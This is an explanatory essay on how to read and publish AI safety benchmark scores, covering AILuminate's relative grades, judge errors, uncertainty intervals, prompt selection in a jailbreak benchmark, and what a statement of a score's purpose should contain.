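Suppose there are 100 serious attempts a year, 10 percent get past the safeguards, and the model's help raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 1 percent. That adds 0.09 attacks a year, or about one every 11 years. If there are only ten attempts a year and the model's help raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, it adds one attack every 1,000 years. Testing the safeguards would give the same 10 percent in both cases.

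The EU code has good reason to define tiers by capability. If skilled testers can't get useful help from a model with its safeguards removed, the company doesn't need to know how many people would attempt an attack. Once the model can give such help, the decision depends on how long experts take to break the safeguards, how much the model helps novices in controlled experiments, and what intelligence agencies know about who might attempt an attack. People will weigh that evidence differently, and a more precise failure rate won't settle the disagreement.

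The evidence is also hard to compare between companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* attributes this to differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats. It adds that evaluations have mostly covered the standard public versions of models and have covered trusted access programmes less consistently, though these programmes can change a model's biological risk. If a programme gives vetted scientists a version with fewer restrictions, testing the public version won't show what someone could do with a scientist's stolen password.

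## How published scores should state their purpose

MLCommons, an industry consortium, designed its general safety benchmark, AILuminate, to give each AI system one grade that non-experts could use. According to *AILuminate*, the grade should help answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?" and "Should we permit use of this system?" A buyer choosing between two products mainly needs a ranking, but someone deciding whether to permit a system needs to know how much harm it is likely to do, which most of AILuminate's grades can't show.

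### How AILuminate computes its grades

The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard. A system's failure rate is the share of its responses that the judge labels as breaking the benchmark's rules. The top grade depends only on this rate, while the other four grades depend on the ratio of this rate to a reference system's failure rate.

The testers set the reference rate by taking the two safest systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and using the higher of their two failure rates. They set one rate for the whole test and one for each hazard. The table shows what the grades would mean with two invented reference rates.

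| Grade | Rule | If the reference fails 2% | If the reference fails 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 1% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1–3% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3–6% | 1.5–3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more | 3% or more |

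A system that fails 2.5 percent of the prompts is rated Good in the first case and Fair in the second, although its behavior is the same. The benchmark's makers expect the reference to get safer over time, which would raise the standard for everyone. A rising standard puts useful pressure on developers, but it also means that Good ratings from different years can represent different failure rates.

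The choice of reference systems matters too. For the consortium's newer test of resistance to jailbreaks, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* raises the size limit to 31 billion parameters and uses the second-safest system under that limit as the reference. Only three systems that small completed the test, so a grade of Good means roughly as many violations as the middle one of the three.

A judge's mistakes affect the two kinds of grade differently. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5 percent of safe responses, a perfectly safe system has a measured failure rate of 0.5 percent and can't be graded Excellent. It can still be graded Very Good, because the same judge also inflates the reference rate.

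Chance can change a system's grade. Suppose a system fails 336 of the 12,000 prompts and the reference fails 240, a ratio of 1.4. If chance affected the two results independently, the 95 percent interval for the ratio is about 1.2 to 1.65, which includes ratios in both the Good and Fair ranges. For a single hazard with 1,000 prompts and the same failure rates, the interval is about 0.8 to 2.5.

The overall grade also gives every hazard the same weight. If a system failed 240 weapons prompts (24 percent of the prompts for that hazard) and no others, its overall failure rate would be 2 percent. That equals the reference rate in the first case, so its overall grade would be Good. A reader could see the problem in the separate weapons grade.

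MLCommons' Q&A page *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes the grade Good as a "competitive level of safety" in one answer and as the "minimum acceptable level of safety" in another. The ratio compares a system with small open models, which supports the first description but can't settle the second, a judgment about how much harm is tolerable. If those models were all unsafe, an equally unsafe system would still be graded Good.

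The list of graded systems is also incomplete. MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met the requirements for inclusion but are missing because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave them out. The system with the best grade on such a page is therefore the safest only among those whose providers didn't object.

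### Scores published only as changes

A developer might publish only the change from its previous model, such as "10 percent fewer violations". If both models faced the same prompts, judge and settings, a reader can infer that the new model did better on that test, but not how often it fails. The failure rate could have fallen from 20 to 18 percent or from 0.01 to 0.009 percent.

A reader told only that failures fell by 10 percent also can't tell whether the improvement is real. On a test of 10,000 prompts, a drop from 100 failures to 90 could easily be luck, but a drop from 5,000 to 4,500 could not.

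The wording can also leave the size of the improvement unclear. If "10 percent" means 10 percentage points, the old model must have failed at least 10 percent of the prompts, so the reader learns a minimum for its failure rate. If the developer instead reports the change in safe responses, a gain of one percentage point could halve the number of harmful responses, if safe responses rose from 98 to 99 percent, or remove only one in 50, if they rose from 50 to 51 percent.

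Readers can combine changes across several releases if the developer keeps the test the same. When each of five releases has 20 percent fewer violations than the one before, the latest model fails about a third as often as the original. Once the developer publishes any one model's failure rate, readers can work out the rest. If the original failed 6 percent of the prompts, the latest fails about 2 percent. The developer must already have these rates, because it couldn't have calculated the changes without them.

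### What a purpose statement should contain

A few sentences next to a score could prevent most of these misreadings. Researchers who have studied safety benchmarks suggested several of the points those sentences should cover.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ask for the full scoring set-up, including the judge's version, instructions and threshold, evidence of the judge's accuracy, and the rule for combining labels into a score. They would also like developers to list the set-ups they considered and explain their choice, because otherwise a developer could try five judges and publish the lowest rate.

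Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to state which risks they leave out and what they assume about deployment. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they surveyed state such blind spots. They also recommend calling a result an "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" instead of a "probability".

The table combines these recommendations with some that follow from the arithmetic in earlier sections, which it marks as synthesis.

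| Subject | What to state | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who the score is for and what it should help them decide | Synthesis |
| Order or level | Whether the score supports a ranking, a rate or both | Synthesis |
| Target distribution | The requests that a rate covers and the source of their frequencies, or "none" | Yu and colleagues, in part |
| Items | How testers chose and dropped prompts, and which models' responses they used to do it | Synthesis |
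| Weights | How much each prompt or category counts | *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* |
| Judge | Its version, instructions and threshold, and its error rates on responses like those in the test | *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* |
| Uncertainty | An interval for the difference between models, for the rate, or for both | Yu and colleagues on intervals; the distinction is synthesis |
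| Limits | Conclusions that the score doesn't support | Both papers |

A target distribution has to include frequencies. MLCommons describes the people its prompts imitate as naive or moderately knowledgeable users who mean to harm others or themselves. A company can learn from this what kind of user the test covers, but it would still need to know how many of its own users are like that and what they ask for.

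### Why the selection rule and the judge's errors need detail

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark has an unusually full description of how its prompts were selected, so outsiders can work out some of the effects of that selection. Its developers ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 systems. For each hazard, they kept the prompts on which the judge had flagged at least two of the 12 responses, ranked these by the number of safe responses, and took the top 75. Two people then picked 24 of the 75, preferring short, clear requests that would be easy to turn into jailbreaks.

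The ranking starts with prompts that had exactly two flagged responses, a failure rate of about 17 percent. The benchmark's makers later ran the chosen prompts on eight systems without any jailbreak and found an average failure rate of 11 percent. That average depends partly on the selection rule, and requiring five flagged responses would probably have raised it.

The rule can also select prompts because the judge made mistakes on them. Suppose that no system fails any of the 1,000 or so prompts for some hazard, and that the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of safe responses at random. About 99 of the prompts would get exactly two false flags, more than enough to fill all 75 places. The two reviewers would have little reason to notice, since the prompts themselves would be fine.

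Disclosure also helps when something goes wrong. One of the 11 attacks that counted towards the results used a version of Qwen 2.5 in generating its prompts, and the same model was also one of the systems under test. The benchmark's makers discovered the overlap after the test, kept the result and reported the problem. They calculated that dropping the attack could lower the model's failure rate R by at most (1 − R)/10, which would be 6 percentage points if R were 40 percent. They add that dropping the attack wouldn't change the model's grade.

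Published error rates for a judge should come with a description of the responses used to measure them. The jailbreak benchmark's judge was checked on 859 human-labelled responses, and it flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. If it had done the same throughout the test, the measured failure rate would have been at least 37.9 percent. Yet the eight systems averaged 18.65 percent, even with the jailbreaks. The judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the test, perhaps because the test contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. So readers can't use the published error rates to correct the published failure rates.

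### Two statements for models A and B

A statement for the earlier ranking of models A and B on 80 selected prompts might read as follows, with invented details about the labelling:

> This test ranks models A and B for buyers who are choosing between them. It has no target distribution and does not estimate how often either model will cause harm in use. We started with 1,000 risky requests and kept the 80 that best separated earlier models. We dropped 900 that those models almost always handled safely and 20 that they almost always failed. Every request counts equally. Two people labelled all 160 responses without knowing which model wrote them, and a third person decided the six on which they disagreed. A failed 8 requests and B failed 32, a difference of 30 percentage points (95 percent interval: 17 to 43). A model that fails on requests like the 900 we dropped could still look safe on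 this test.

With so few responses, people can label them all, which avoids the errors of an automatic judge. The last sentence is there because model C tied with A on these 80 prompts but was the worst of the three on the full pool.

For a rate, the company with two million messages a month could publish this:

> This test estimates how many harmful responses models A and B would give on our website in a month. We will accept at most 100. The target distribution is the two million messages customers sent in October. We searched them for risky requests, found 2,000 and ran both models on every one. Each request counts once. Two people labelled all 4,000 responses, and a third settled disagreements. A gave 54 harmful responses (95 percent interval for a similar month: 41 to 70) and B gave 102 (83 to 124). These figures leave out harmful responses to any messages our search missed. They do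 not apply to other websites or to people who try to bypass the models' safeguards.

The interval for B includes 100, so the company can't yet tell whether B would meet its limit in a typical month. The interval for A is well below 100, but A could still exceed the limit if the search missed enough harmful responses. Suppose the company also checked 3,000 random messages from the rest of the traffic and found no harmful responses. By the 3/n rule, the rate in the rest of the traffic could still be as high as 0.1 percent, or about 2,000 harmful responses a month. The upper end of A's interval is 70, which leaves room for fewer than 30 missed responses. To show that the search missed so few, the company would have to check about 200,000 random messages and find no harmful responses.

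Few companies would pay people to read that many. They could reasonably assume that questions about parcels rarely lead to harm, but they should identify this as an assumption in the published statement.

A single test can support both a ranking and a rate if the testers draw prompts with known probabilities and weight the results, as in the earlier test of 100 prompts. Their statement of purpose would then have to include those probabilities and specify whether the rate applies to the prompt pool or to real traffic.

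### Will anyone read the statement?

People often ignore caveats. A chapter highlight in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely used annual survey of the field, says that several frontier models received "Very Good" or "Good" safety ratings on AILuminate, but it doesn't mention the reference system. OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard prompts don't represent ordinary traffic, but anyone can copy the scores without the warning.

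A better defence is to publish the main result in a form that is hard to misuse. Readers can't multiply "less than half as many violations as the reference system" by two million messages to predict the number of violations. AILuminate's grades have the same advantage over percentages. But a word like "Good" suggests that a system is safe enough, so it would be better to print the comparison itself. The number of failures can go in the statement underneath, for readers who want to check the size of the difference.

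A rate should include its unit and setting wherever it appears, for example "2.7 harmful responses per 100,000 messages on this website". Some people will still quote the number alone, but a regulator or journalist who questions their claim could check it against the full published rate.

### Disclosure and training on the test

Developers may train on published prompts, deliberately or by accident, but testers can state a score's purpose without publishing the prompts. For example, a buyer can learn how to read the score from the statement "We kept the 80 prompts that best separated earlier models", which gives developers almost nothing to train on.

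MLCommons divides its prompts into 12,000 public ones for practice and 12,000 hidden ones for official grades, balanced so that a system should score about the same on both. Comparing the two scores can therefore reveal training on the public set. For example, if a system failed 120 practice prompts and 360 official ones, the gap would be about 11 times its standard error, far too large to be due to chance. This check doesn't yet work for the jailbreak benchmark, which took its prompts from the public set. Its makers plan to switch to the hidden set.

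Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether hidden prompts are realistic or whether the judge is fair. Khan and Hadfield-Menell want the judge's identity and instructions to be public, whereas MLCommons withholds both so that developers can't tune their systems to score well with that particular judge. MLCommons publishes the scoring rules and the judge's measured error rates, and keeps the rest for authorised reviewers. That seems a sensible compromise for a test that companies have a commercial reason to beat. A reliable error rate is more useful to buyers than the judge's name, and a regulator can ask to see everything in confidence.

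Researchers who publish a benchmark mainly for other researchers have less reason to keep the judge's instructions secret. Their readers need the exact wording to repeat the work, because small changes to it can move a failure rate by many points.

### Private traffic data

Companies can't publish what their users type, and AILuminate describes using prompts recorded from real users as "almost impossible" because of privacy requirements and the nature of the prompts. This doesn't prevent anyone from publishing a ranking, as long as a single ability describes the models well enough. The statement of purpose can then give the target distribution as "none".

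To estimate a rate, the developer and the company using the model can each supply part of the calculation. The developer publishes a failure rate for each kind of request, such as model A's rates on easy, discriminating and very hard ones. The company then weights those rates by how often it receives each kind, without having to reveal those frequencies. Model A would give 54 harmful responses in two million messages with the pool's mixture of risky requests, but only about seven with the earlier example's easier mixture.

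The method works only if each kind of request is narrow enough that the company's requests of that kind are about as hard as the developer's. The company can check this by running a few hundred of its own risky requests through the model and comparing the results with the developer's figures.

A developer with its own traffic can also publish the final rate and describe the traffic, including the dates and products covered and any users left out. OpenAI has published rates per 100,000 responses this way without releasing the underlying conversations. Outsiders can't reproduce such a rate, so they have to trust the developer or an auditor who has seen the data. But they can tell which users and months it covers and whether their own use is similar.
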